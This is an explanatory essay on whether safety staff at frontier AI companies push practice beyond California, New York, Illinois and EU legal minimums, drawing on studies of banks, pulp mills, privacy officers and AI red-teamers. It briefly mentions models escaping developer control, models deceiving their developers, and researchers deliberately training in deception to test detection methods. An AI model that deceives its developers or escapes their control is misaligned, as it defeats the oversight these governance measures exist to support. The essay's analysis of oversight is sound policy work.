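# Whether safety staff inside AI companies push practice above the legal minimum

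## Legal minimums and the people who work on safety at AI companies

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few laws, most of them less than two years old, now cover how these companies handle the most serious dangers of their models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. The companies also employ safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's models. The question is whether those employees make their companies do more than the law requires.

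The question arises because companies often treat the legal minimum as the target. The legal minimum is the least that binding law requires of a company, and it doesn't include voluntary promises to a government. A company that habitually treats this minimum as the goal has a minimum-compliance culture. Anyone there who wants to do more, such as a researcher who wants another month of testing, has to justify it, while stopping at the minimum needs no justification.

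One reply is that AI is different, because frontier developers employ researchers who want more than the law requires and will push for it. If that is right, companies do more with safety staff than they would without them. This is hard to show, because a company with no safety team might still test its models carefully out of concern for its customers, its reputation or possible lawsuits.

### Safety frameworks

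Much of the law depends on safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. Companies give them different names, including "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". Twelve companies published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025).

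The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. In a hypothetical example, a company runs a trial in which volunteers with basic biology training plan the steps for making a dangerous virus, half with the model's help and half with only a search engine. Under its framework, if the group using the model gets substantially further, the company will not release the model until two conditions are met: its filters stop nearly all requests for this kind of help when expert testers try to get round them, and its computer security could keep out a well-funded criminal group.

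Real frameworks are often less definite than that, and how definite they are matters more now that the law refers to them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, 2025). Its heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards follow from them, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how it manages the risks of models that only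 its own staff use.

The company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury.

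None of this sets a level of safety. SB 53 does not prohibit any model capability, require any specific safeguard or set a test result that bars a release. A company that found a serious catastrophic risk in a model, published a truthful summary and released the model anyway would break SB 53 only if its own framework ruled that out. Other law, such as negligence, might still apply. California's legislators said they intended to create more transparency, and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

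New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) took up in January copies most of California's wording but is slightly stricter in places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, and the company must report an incident within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, including further reporting and publication duties. New York could therefore raise its legal minimum without a new statute, though mainly in what companies must disclose.

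Illinois's SB 315 became law on July 6, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the framework duty begins only in 2028. The law's main novelty, a yearly audit by an independent third party, also begins in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the act's framework section, so a company that faithfully keeps a weak framework can pass.

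European law goes further by requiring companies to reduce the danger as well as document it. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", in the wording of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Systemic risks are large-scale harms specific to such models, for example to public health or security. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

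The article does not state how much risk may remain after mitigation. For that, most companies rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show compliance in other ways. Still, the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, add a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps to make them acceptable, which can mean restricting, withdrawing or not releasing the model.

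That comes close to requiring a level of safety, except that each signatory sets the level by describing and justifying its own criteria for "acceptable". The Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted framework and the reasons for going ahead with each model, so it can object. It has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will treat a weak justification.

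| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it set a level of safety? | Deadline for incident reports | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
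| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Partly: companies must mitigate risk, and signatories set and justify their own limit | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

The three state laws also set a 24-hour deadline where an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

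### Whoever writes the framework partly sets the floor

All three state laws let the attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If safety staff persuade their company to promise two weeks of outside testing before every major release, skipping that testing breaks the law once the company has published the promise in its framework. Whoever writes the framework therefore sets part of the company's legal minimum, and two companies under the same statute can have quite different minimums.

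It also gives a company that aims only for minimum compliance a reason to promise little. A promise that it "may consider" pausing is much harder to break than a promise to test for two weeks. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks used such phrases for major steps like halting development. They scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down in 2025, which may differ from what they did. Still, the gap between the median and 54 percent suggests that most companies could have promised much more by adopting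 practices their peers already had.

The fines probably add little pressure in either direction. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that the heavier duties cover, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would violate a framework. SB 53 also lets a company lower the minimum it must meet by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Some companies had already weakened commitments in earlier revisions.

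In Europe, staff at one company can raise the minimum standard for others. Signatories of the code commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reads as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. The code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as working best. If researchers at one developer invent a better test and researchers at other companies adopt it, the remaining signatories will find it hard to justify leaving it out. The American laws require only that a framework describe how the company approaches industry-consensus best practices.

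This makes "more than the law requires" an awkward measure of what safety staff achieve. A company that keeps a strict promise is only complying with the law, even if its researchers argued for a year to get that promise into the text. It makes more sense to ask what the company would have promised and done without them.

### What safety staff do

Part of the work is testing what a model can do. Testers ask it dangerous questions, set it tasks such as breaking into a computer network, and try to talk it out of its refusals, which is known as red-teaming. They also run trials like the virus-planning one described above. Without these measurements, a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold in its framework, and a poor test can miss a model's abilities.

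Alignment researchers study whether a model reliably does what its developers intend, including when it could do something else without being caught. Some train a model to have a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, and then check whether their methods can detect it.

Other teams build safeguards. They train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, restrict a new model to vetted users at first, and watch for misuse after release. Safety staff also contribute to the report that accompanies a launch, often called a system card, which can serve as the transparency report required by SB 53. Some work on policy, drafting and revising the safety framework and dealing with regulators. After the laws of the past two years, the policy staff may have more influence on the legal minimum than their numbers suggest.

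Safety work and product work overlap. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and a better product, so a company would pay for much of that work anyway. The counterweight argument depends on the work a company has less commercial reason to do, such as tests that delay a launch or safeguards that annoy paying customers.

Several groups other than safety staff also check a company's conduct. Compliance lawyers advise on whether the company meets its obligations, so they judge its conduct against the legal minimum. Internal auditors check whether colleagues follow the company's procedures, and they report to the board. They would notice that a team had skipped a required test, but they would not normally design a better one. Outside evaluators test the models themselves. Under the European code they get free access to a released model, including the version with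 the fewest safeguards, and the company can usually delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Safety staff know the models better than any of these groups and see them earlier, but their pay and promotion depend on the company whose products they assess.

### Who decides on a launch

Safety staff normally supply evidence for launch decisions, which senior executives make. Under the arrangement that the European code presumes to be adequate, the executives who run research or products are also responsible for the risks their models create. Another executive, who must not be responsible for research or products, monitors how the company handles those risks and carries out the assessments. A board committee oversees the process, and internal audit checks it. That part of the code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto, but the company must tell the AI Office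 how it reached its decision to go ahead.

As of 2025, Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most AI companies' safety frameworks who made the final decision or who could block it. Only Anthropic's framework described something like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit.

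## What a safety team must do to raise practice above the law

For safety staff to raise a company's practice above the legal minimum, five things have to be true:

1. The staff aim higher than the law.
2. They find dangers that the law does not make the company look for.
3. They raise those dangers with someone who can decide what to do.
4. The decision changes, even when the change is costly.
5. The team keeps its position, so that it can do the same again.

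If any of these fails, the company may still do more than the law requires, but probably for some other reason. Even people who encourage researchers to join AI companies are cautious about how often all five hold. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience" through internal complaints, whistleblowing or resignation, but adds that in many cases this probably won't make a difference, and could backfire.

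### What would show each condition false

Safety staff aim higher than the law if they ask for tests or safeguards that no statute requires and that the company has not already promised. They would not be doing this if their recommendations rarely went beyond what the compliance lawyers already wanted. One possible reason for such a failure is that AI companies pay employees partly in shares. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith wrote that staff who hold shares and influence trade-offs between safety and commercial gain lose money when they decide in favour of safety, and that this can bias their safety evaluations. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for the time being. An Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly ever came to mind when arguing internally for something commercially costly, and that the social environment and the wish to keep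 a high-status job were stronger pressures. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. Nobody in the exchange had data, but both sides agreed that working at the company can distort a person's judgement.

To raise practice above the law, a safety team has to find serious problems that the law misses. It is not doing so if outside testers, customers or accidents keep revealing dangers that it missed, or if it runs only the tests listed in the company's published framework, since the law already holds the company to those. Even a capable team can fail if its access to information is restricted. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes a hypothetical careless AI company in which only ten employees worry seriously that its models might act against their developers' intentions. One commenter on the essay had heard that companies already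 limit the flow of information between teams to some extent. Another thought that this need not be deliberate, because information normally flows poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people.

The condition about raising dangers fails if employees who know of a danger keep quiet, or if their warning stops at a manager who can't delay anything. At Boeing, employees' warnings did not change the design of the 737 MAX. Anthropic's framework promised a way around an unhelpful manager. Stelling and colleagues quote its commitment to let staff report anonymously to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and to send reports about that officer's conduct to the board. But this process only covers breaches of the framework. The dangers that matter here are the ones the framework doesn't mention, and an employee who finds one has no breach to report.

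The test of whether a safety team changes decisions is how the company responds to suggestions that are hard to adopt. A company that accepts every easy suggestion and rejects every hard one would fail. Managers failed the same test in 1986, when they heard engineers' objections to launching the space shuttle Challenger and went ahead. Shlegeris expects that the ten employees could get only easy measures through, because colleagues would undo anything that made their own work harder. One commenter replied that almost no useful measures leave everyone else's work unaffected, although monitoring a company's internal use of its models after the fact might come close. If Shlegeris and the commenter are both right, a small team without support from senior executives can achieve very little.

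The last condition fails if the company dissolves the team, moves its members to other work, or reverses their measures after they leave. It can also fail more slowly, through hiring. Another commenter on Shlegeris's essay worried that a company might decide that people concerned about misaligned AI constantly cause problems, and stop employing them. The last two conditions therefore conflict, because staff may lose their position if they press every objection but change little if they save their objections for the worst cases.

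### A numerical example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safety team finds a given danger with probability 0.8. If it finds the danger, it raises it with someone who can decide with probability 0.5. If it raises the danger, the company acts on it with probability 0.4. The chance that the team changes the decision is the product of the three:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

Out of 100 such dangers, the team finds 80 and raises 40, and the company acts on 16.

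| Scenario | Found | Raised, if found | Acted on, if raised | Chance of a changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Staff raise everything they find | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| The company acts twice as often | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Perfect detection adds only 0.04, because the team already finds most dangers and the company still fails to act on most of them. With these numbers, a company gains little from hiring more testers if it makes launch decisions the same way as before. Better detection would help far more if the team found only one danger in ten, so the example shows how the steps combine but doesn't show which step is weakest at any real company.

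The steps are also unlikely to be independent. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of people who work in software development, found support for a feedback loop in which employees speak up less after others disregard their concerns. Suppose the company halves the share of objections it acts on, to 0.2, and discouraged staff then halve the share of problems they raise, to 0.25. The chance of a changed decision falls to 0.04, a quarter of the starting figure.

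The product does not account for whether the team lasts. If one danger comes up each year for three years, a permanent team changes 0.48 decisions on average. If the company has a 30 percent chance of dissolving the team after each year, the average falls to about 0.35.

### Overruled, ignored and never told

In the starting case, 64 of the dangers the team found did not change any decision. Executives never heard about 40 of them, because staff kept quiet or a lower-level manager did not pass the warning on. Executives ignored or overruled the other 24. They ignore an objection if they receive it but never consider it, perhaps because it sits in an appendix to a long launch report. They overrule it if they understand it and go ahead anyway.

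The remedy depends on whether executives never heard an objection, ignored it, or overruled it. Anonymous reporting helps only if they have not heard it. Requiring executives to answer objections in writing makes objections harder to ignore. If executives overrule objections, staff need either stop authority (the formal power to halt a launch until someone settles the objection) or executives with different incentives.

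Executives may also be right to overrule an objection. Safety staff can be wrong about a danger, or be right about it but misjudge the downsides of waiting, and a company that accepted every objection might never release anything. An acceptance rate of 0.4 is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. It would be more worrying if executives overruled well-supported objections as often as weak ones.

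After an accident, it can be hard to establish which of the three happened. Executives have a reason to claim that nobody raised the problem, so messages and minutes from the time are better evidence than later accounts. But companies also have a reason not to create such records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a review may help to establish negligence in court if it shows that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately. It lists such legal considerations among the reasons employees may censor themselves. The risk of liability can also help an objector, since executives may hesitate to overrule a warning that a court could read later.

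### What the company would have done without the team

Even if a company delays a launch after its safety staff ask for a delay, they may not be the cause. The counterfactual test asks what the company would have done without the team. Several other things can make a company cautious:

- The law may already require the step, including through a promise in the company's published framework.
- A government may ask for a delay or a restriction without having the legal power to order one.
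- Journalists may be about to publish a story, or the company may expect one.
- Customers may refuse to buy a model that leaks their data or behaves unpredictably.
- A recent accident, at the company or at a competitor, may have frightened its executives.

These causes can make the team's real effect smaller than its record suggests. Suppose a customer or an outside tester also found 10 of the 100 dangers in the example, and the company would have changed course on those 10 without the team. If all 10 are among the 16 credited to the team, it made a difference in only 6.

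A safety team's effect is measured by comparison with a company that has no safety team. What one more researcher would add is a separate question. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a critic of the AI companies does not expect an extra researcher inside one of them to substantially improve the odds of a good outcome. That could be true even if removing the whole team would make the company far more reckless. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of any reasoning about who would otherwise have been hired, because the person a company chooses is probably better at the work than the next candidate, and the effects of replacement are usually too hard to model.

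Comparing companies that have strong safety teams with companies that don't can mislead about how much influence the teams have. Founders who worry about AI are more likely to hire safety staff and also more likely to be cautious without them, so the comparison would exaggerate the staff's influence. It can also understate that influence when companies copy each other. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within about a year. If so, staff at one company changed practice at others, and comparing those companies would miss some of that effect. Better evidence comes from comparing a single company's launch plan before and after an objection, or its conduct before and after it dissolved a team.

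### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose a safety team asks for more time, and the company delays a launch by a week and then releases the model unchanged. The delay still raised the company's practice if staff used the week to run another test and executives would have held the model back after a bad result, even though the test found nothing. It did not if nobody tested anything, or if the release date was fixed whatever the result.

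A safety team that never objects to anything may have no influence, or developers may anticipate its objections and add the safeguards before they show it a model. In the second case the team passes the counterfactual test, but a count of successful objections would put its influence at zero. To tell the two cases apart, one could ask developers why they added each safeguard, or see whether they stop adding them after the team has gone.

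If executives record a safety team's objection but overrule it, the objection fails the test for that launch, because the company releases the same model on the same day as it would have without the objection. But if similar harm later occurs and the company's lawyers point to the old objection, executives may listen the next time. The team then deserves some credit for that decision, though the accident and the fear of being sued also contributed.

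Finally, a team may persuade its company to test every model for a month before employees can use it, and a legislature may later require the same of all developers. The company is then only complying with the law, but the team is no less useful than before. If legislators copied the company's rule, the team may have raised the minimum for every company, but that depends on whether legislators would have passed a similar law anyway.

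### Exit, voice and loyalty

Safety staff who lose an argument can keep objecting, leave, or stay and say nothing. The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of the first two options. When a firm or other organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes some people stay and use voice even though they could leave.

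Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice. If parents who are unhappy with a public school can move their children to a private one, the school loses the people most likely to complain, and its officials may even welcome having fewer complaints. Leading AI researchers can move easily. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. An ordinary safety engineer probably has fewer offers. But if the staff with the strongest objections are also the ones other companies most want to hire, Hirschman's argument suggests that a company could lose its best critics without changing anything.

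However, leaving can mean giving up money. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies often reward people financially for staying longer, at least in the first few years, and that some therefore stay longer than they think they should. Hirschman also came to think that he had underrated voice. His book had treated it as a burden that takes time, effort and sometimes money. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he argued that this burden can become a benefit for the person speaking. This seems plausible for a researcher who joined a company to argue for safety.

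Later writers disagree about whether voice has any power without the threat of exit. *Taking Voice Seriously*, an article on how political scientists have used Hirschman's theory, criticises a 2017 formal model by Clark, Golder and Golder. In the model, a government gives way to a citizen only if it needs that citizen to stay and the citizen would rather leave than give up the disputed benefit. Applied to a company, the model implies that executives listen to researchers they need to keep. The article objects that the model assumes a contest over a fixed prize in which everyone already has all the information. Governments often don't know how their policies affect people, so voice can change their minds by informing them. The same applies to safety staff, perhaps more strongly, because much of their job is finding out what executives don't know about an AI model.

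The article also argues that people who cannot leave are more likely to organise and complain together. If so, people tend to complain when leaving is nearly impossible and to leave when it is very easy, but many in between do neither. Safety staff who would lose valuable shares by resigning may be in that middle group. However, the argument is theoretical and concerns citizens and governments, and nobody has measured where AI researchers fall in this range.

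The political theorist Brian Barry pointed out in 1974 that leaving and speaking out are separate decisions, so a person can do both or neither. Hirschman (1993) found that emigration and mass demonstrations together brought down East Germany's communist government in 1989. A safety researcher who resigns and publishes the reasons also does both, but is no longer at the company to object to the next launch.

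## Whether specialists inside firms aim higher than the law

Safety staff can raise a company's practice above the law only if they want more than the law requires. Some specialists clearly do, and the best-known examples come from accident inquiries, such as the one into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Investigators can demand messages and minutes, so their reports describe internal arguments in unusual detail. But because these inquiries follow accidents, they are a poor guide to how such arguments usually end.

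### Why accident inquiries mislead

Inquiries follow disasters, so they cover only cases where specialists missed the danger, kept quiet or lost the argument. When engineers object and managers postpone a launch, usually nothing goes wrong and nobody investigates. As an invented example, suppose engineers object to 100 launches, managers give way on 80, and 2 of the other 20 end in disaster. Investigators would examine only those 2 launches and find that managers overruled the engineers both times, even though managers gave way in 80% of all cases.

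Studies of admired companies mislead in the other direction. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) warn that most detailed case studies of environmentally responsible firms are success stories, and that generalising from them would be very dangerous. Studying a range of firms, good and bad, is a better way to learn whether those with stronger specialists behave differently.

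### Banks with powerful risk officers

The largest comparison of this kind comes from banking. A chief risk officer oversees all of a bank's risks and may have to restrain traders whose bonuses depend on taking risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied all 72 publicly listed companies among the 100 largest American bank holding companies, regardless of their records. Together, these 72 held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007.

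For each bank and year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of the strength of risk management from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
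- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They then compared the index with each bank's tail risk, defined as the average loss on its shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13 percent lower, which would reduce that average to roughly 4.1 percent. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

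The index is a poor guide to how any single bank will fare. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue in 2008, scored 0.48 before the crisis, compared with 1.18 for JPMorgan Chase. But Wachovia, which came close to failing that year, scored 0.83.

A cautious bank might hire a strong risk officer and also take fewer risks for other reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture. They also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management around the Russian financial crisis of 1998, and the link with lower tail risk remained. They still think it is very difficult to rule out that some banks strengthened their risk management as part of becoming more cautious in general.

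The index also combines the risk officer's power with the quality of the board's oversight. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with the board's oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither part alone predicted tail risk. The study therefore supports having a powerful risk officer backed by an active, experienced board more than having a risk officer alone. Because it measures losses, it can't show whether risk officers asked for more than regulators required.

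Shareholders gave executives little reason to strengthen these officers before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Banks with a higher index had better share returns during the crisis, but Ellul and Yerramilli found no such link in ordinary years.

### Pulp mills that polluted less than the law allowed

Pulp mills show more about whether firms aim higher than the law, because their permits state how much pollution they may release. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton studied 14 mills in Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand that used similar technology. They chose eight only for their location, three for an excellent environmental reputation, two for an average or poor one, and one because it shared an owner with two others. They conducted about 70 interviews and collected pollution figures for 1998 and 1999.

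All the mills generally complied with their permits, and most did much better than required. At the nine American and Canadian mills with comparable figures, organic water pollution averaged 38 percent of the legal limit and ranged from 18 to 85 percent.

This doesn't prove that anyone at the mills wanted to do more than the law required. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, point out that firms build in a margin of safety, like a motorist who drives slightly below the speed limit on a well-policed road. A mill that installs enough equipment to stay legal on its worst day will be far below the limit on a normal day, even if the company aims only to comply with the law.

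Spending that no law required is better evidence. One Canadian mill spent $13 million on odour control that its permit did not require, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. Its managers said they wanted to pacify the local community. An environmental manager at an American mill told Gunningham and colleagues that activists made it easier to ask superiors for improvements, because local people could sue the company but could also reward it.

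Mills whose managers were more committed to environmental goals also tended to pollute less. The researchers classified each mill's management by this commitment before they analysed the pollution figures. Mills run by the most committed group, the "true believers", released an average of 1,288 kilograms of organic pollution a day, compared with 3,607 for the "committed compliers". Across all the mills, the correlation between management style and this kind of pollution was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fourteen mills are too few to separate the effect of management from other causes, and mills whose parent companies had earned more in the early 1990s also tended to be cleaner. The classification also covers a mill's whole management, so it doesn't isolate what the environmental specialists achieved.

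The environmental manager of one mill with a poor local reputation clearly wanted it to do more than it did. The manager called residents' complaints about odour and soot "legitimate beefs", but management had broken off talks with the residents, apparently on instructions from head office.

AI safety staff have less outside help of this kind. People who live near a pulp mill can smell its pollution, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can examine a model before its release.

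### Privacy officers and symbolic compliance

Privacy officers resemble AI safety staff more closely, since they work in technology companies and try to limit what colleagues build. Researchers disagree about how much these officers achieve. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. They later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function* puts the total at almost 100 interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other privacy professionals, and reports that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States. The two researchers told the legal scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that they had also spoken to engineers in the same firms.

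The method favours a positive result, because officers whom peers admire are probably more influential than average, and they have a reason to describe their work as important. The interviews can show what a strong privacy officer does, but not how common such officers are.

The law professor Ari Waldman spent several years interviewing engineers, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies for the book *Industry Unbound* (2021), and reached a much bleaker conclusion. Many engineers had little contact with the privacy office and thought of privacy as data security or as getting users to click a consent notice. Privacy staff filled in assessments and checklists that documented compliance, while the company went on collecting data much as before. Some of these staff sincerely believed they were protecting users. Like Bamberger and Mulligan, Waldman found interviewees through contacts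 and referrals, so this sample is no more representative than theirs.

Both accounts may be accurate. A chief privacy officer can have an ambitious policy and the chief executive's attention while an engineer at the same company has never heard of the policy. Interviews with the head of an AI safety team are therefore weak evidence about what happens to a model.

Waldman built on the work of the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel specialists recommended these to other firms, and they became the accepted sign of a law-abiding employer. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges then came to accept these measures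 as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

Symbolic compliance occurs when a firm's offices and procedures show attention to a rule without changing what the firm does, and it doesn't require bad faith. Edelman accepted that such offices can bring real change, particularly when their staff are committed to the law's purpose. Having a safety team is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

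### What AI staff aim for

An internal red-teamer at an e-commerce company in China described the lowest aim reported in any of these studies. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China, including this one, who red-teamed generative AI or worked close to those who did. The red-teamer said that the company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". The reasons given were that violations were common in the industry, that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. The company was aiming to escape notice, which is a lower aim than meeting the legal minimum.

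The remark describes one tester's understanding of company policy, and the tester may personally have wanted more. Other interviewees did push further than their superiors liked. One, who worked for an outside testing firm, described breaking into a weather-prediction system and pausing its sensors. Angry leaders then ordered the team to stop the attacks. Another said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the team should let the system's defenders win. In a more encouraging case, the developers of an AI therapy product arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when test users seemed distressed, and regarded this as their duty.

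Ren and colleagues conducted only 17 interviews, used two of them to refine their questions, and found participants through social networks and referrals. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red-teaming, and several were university researchers. Those in companies mostly worked on applications such as shopping, fashion and social media. The study shows that such low aims exist, but it can't show how common they are, even in China, and it offers little evidence about staff who test the most capable models.

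Earlier research on American technology companies found that staff had higher aims but little power. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, examined employees whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development. As Ren and colleagues summarise it, these employees struggled to get attention before product launches, to express ethics in the metrics their companies used to measure success, and to keep useful relationships through reorganisations. Raising concerns was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. The study predates the current AI laws, and much of this work concerned issues such as fairness, so it may not describe today's frontier safety teams.

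There is less evidence about frontier developers, but it suggests that their specialists aim higher than the law. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society. Ren and colleagues report that 98 percent agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. At the time, no American or European law required frontier developers to take these steps. On average, respondents from the companies agreed with the survey's proposals slightly more than those from universities and civil society. However, respondents could agree with a proposal without giving anything up, or saying what they would give up for it.

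Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four were former employees of those companies. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Two of the seven current employees said their leaders encouraged staff to discuss such dangers. If so, staff at those companies can at least raise the subject without seeming eccentric, though discussing a danger is still far from delaying a launch because of it.

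The same interviews show that people who worry about a danger don't always want stricter law. Participants disagreed about "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Some thought that any limit precise enough to enforce would miss the real danger or soon look silly. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research. The disclosure duties in California's SB 53 are the same kind of measure.

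Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only about one in seven took part, and those who did may be more worried than their peers. The company participants were research scientists, who may not have worked on safety, and they were not asked whether they had pushed for more than the law required.

### Whether law strengthens specialists or takes up their time

A new law could help specialists by giving them something to cite. A researcher who wants an expensive test can tell executives that leaving it out may lead to a fine, instead of relying on personal conviction. But the law could also displace specialists' work, because someone has to write the reports and prepare for the audits, and in a small team that may be the person who would otherwise have designed a better test. Executives may also start to treat the finished paperwork as proof that the company has done enough.

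The evidence from pulp mills mostly supports the view that law helps. Kagan and colleagues conclude that the largest cuts in pollution came from expensive equipment, and that mills usually bought it in response to existing or expected rules. A rule that bound every competitor made the cost easier to accept. Law also gave outsiders more influence. In New Zealand, a statute allowed residents to challenge changes to a mill's permit, and Gunningham and colleagues report that one mill faced 169 submissions. British Columbia published a list of firms with recurring environmental problems, and managers there feared the public reaction more than they feared the regulator.

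However, stricter enforcement did not explain which mills were cleanest. American regulators relied more on detailed rules and penalties than Canadian regulators did, but American mills were no cleaner on average. A demanding standard that outsiders can check may therefore help specialists more than a long list of instructions.

The Chinese interviews support the view that law displaces better work. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and tested whether a government chatbot would produce them. At a social media company, four team members each monitored a separate set of keywords, and one said their discussions never went beyond the list. Such a team might comply fully and still miss dangers that were not on the list.

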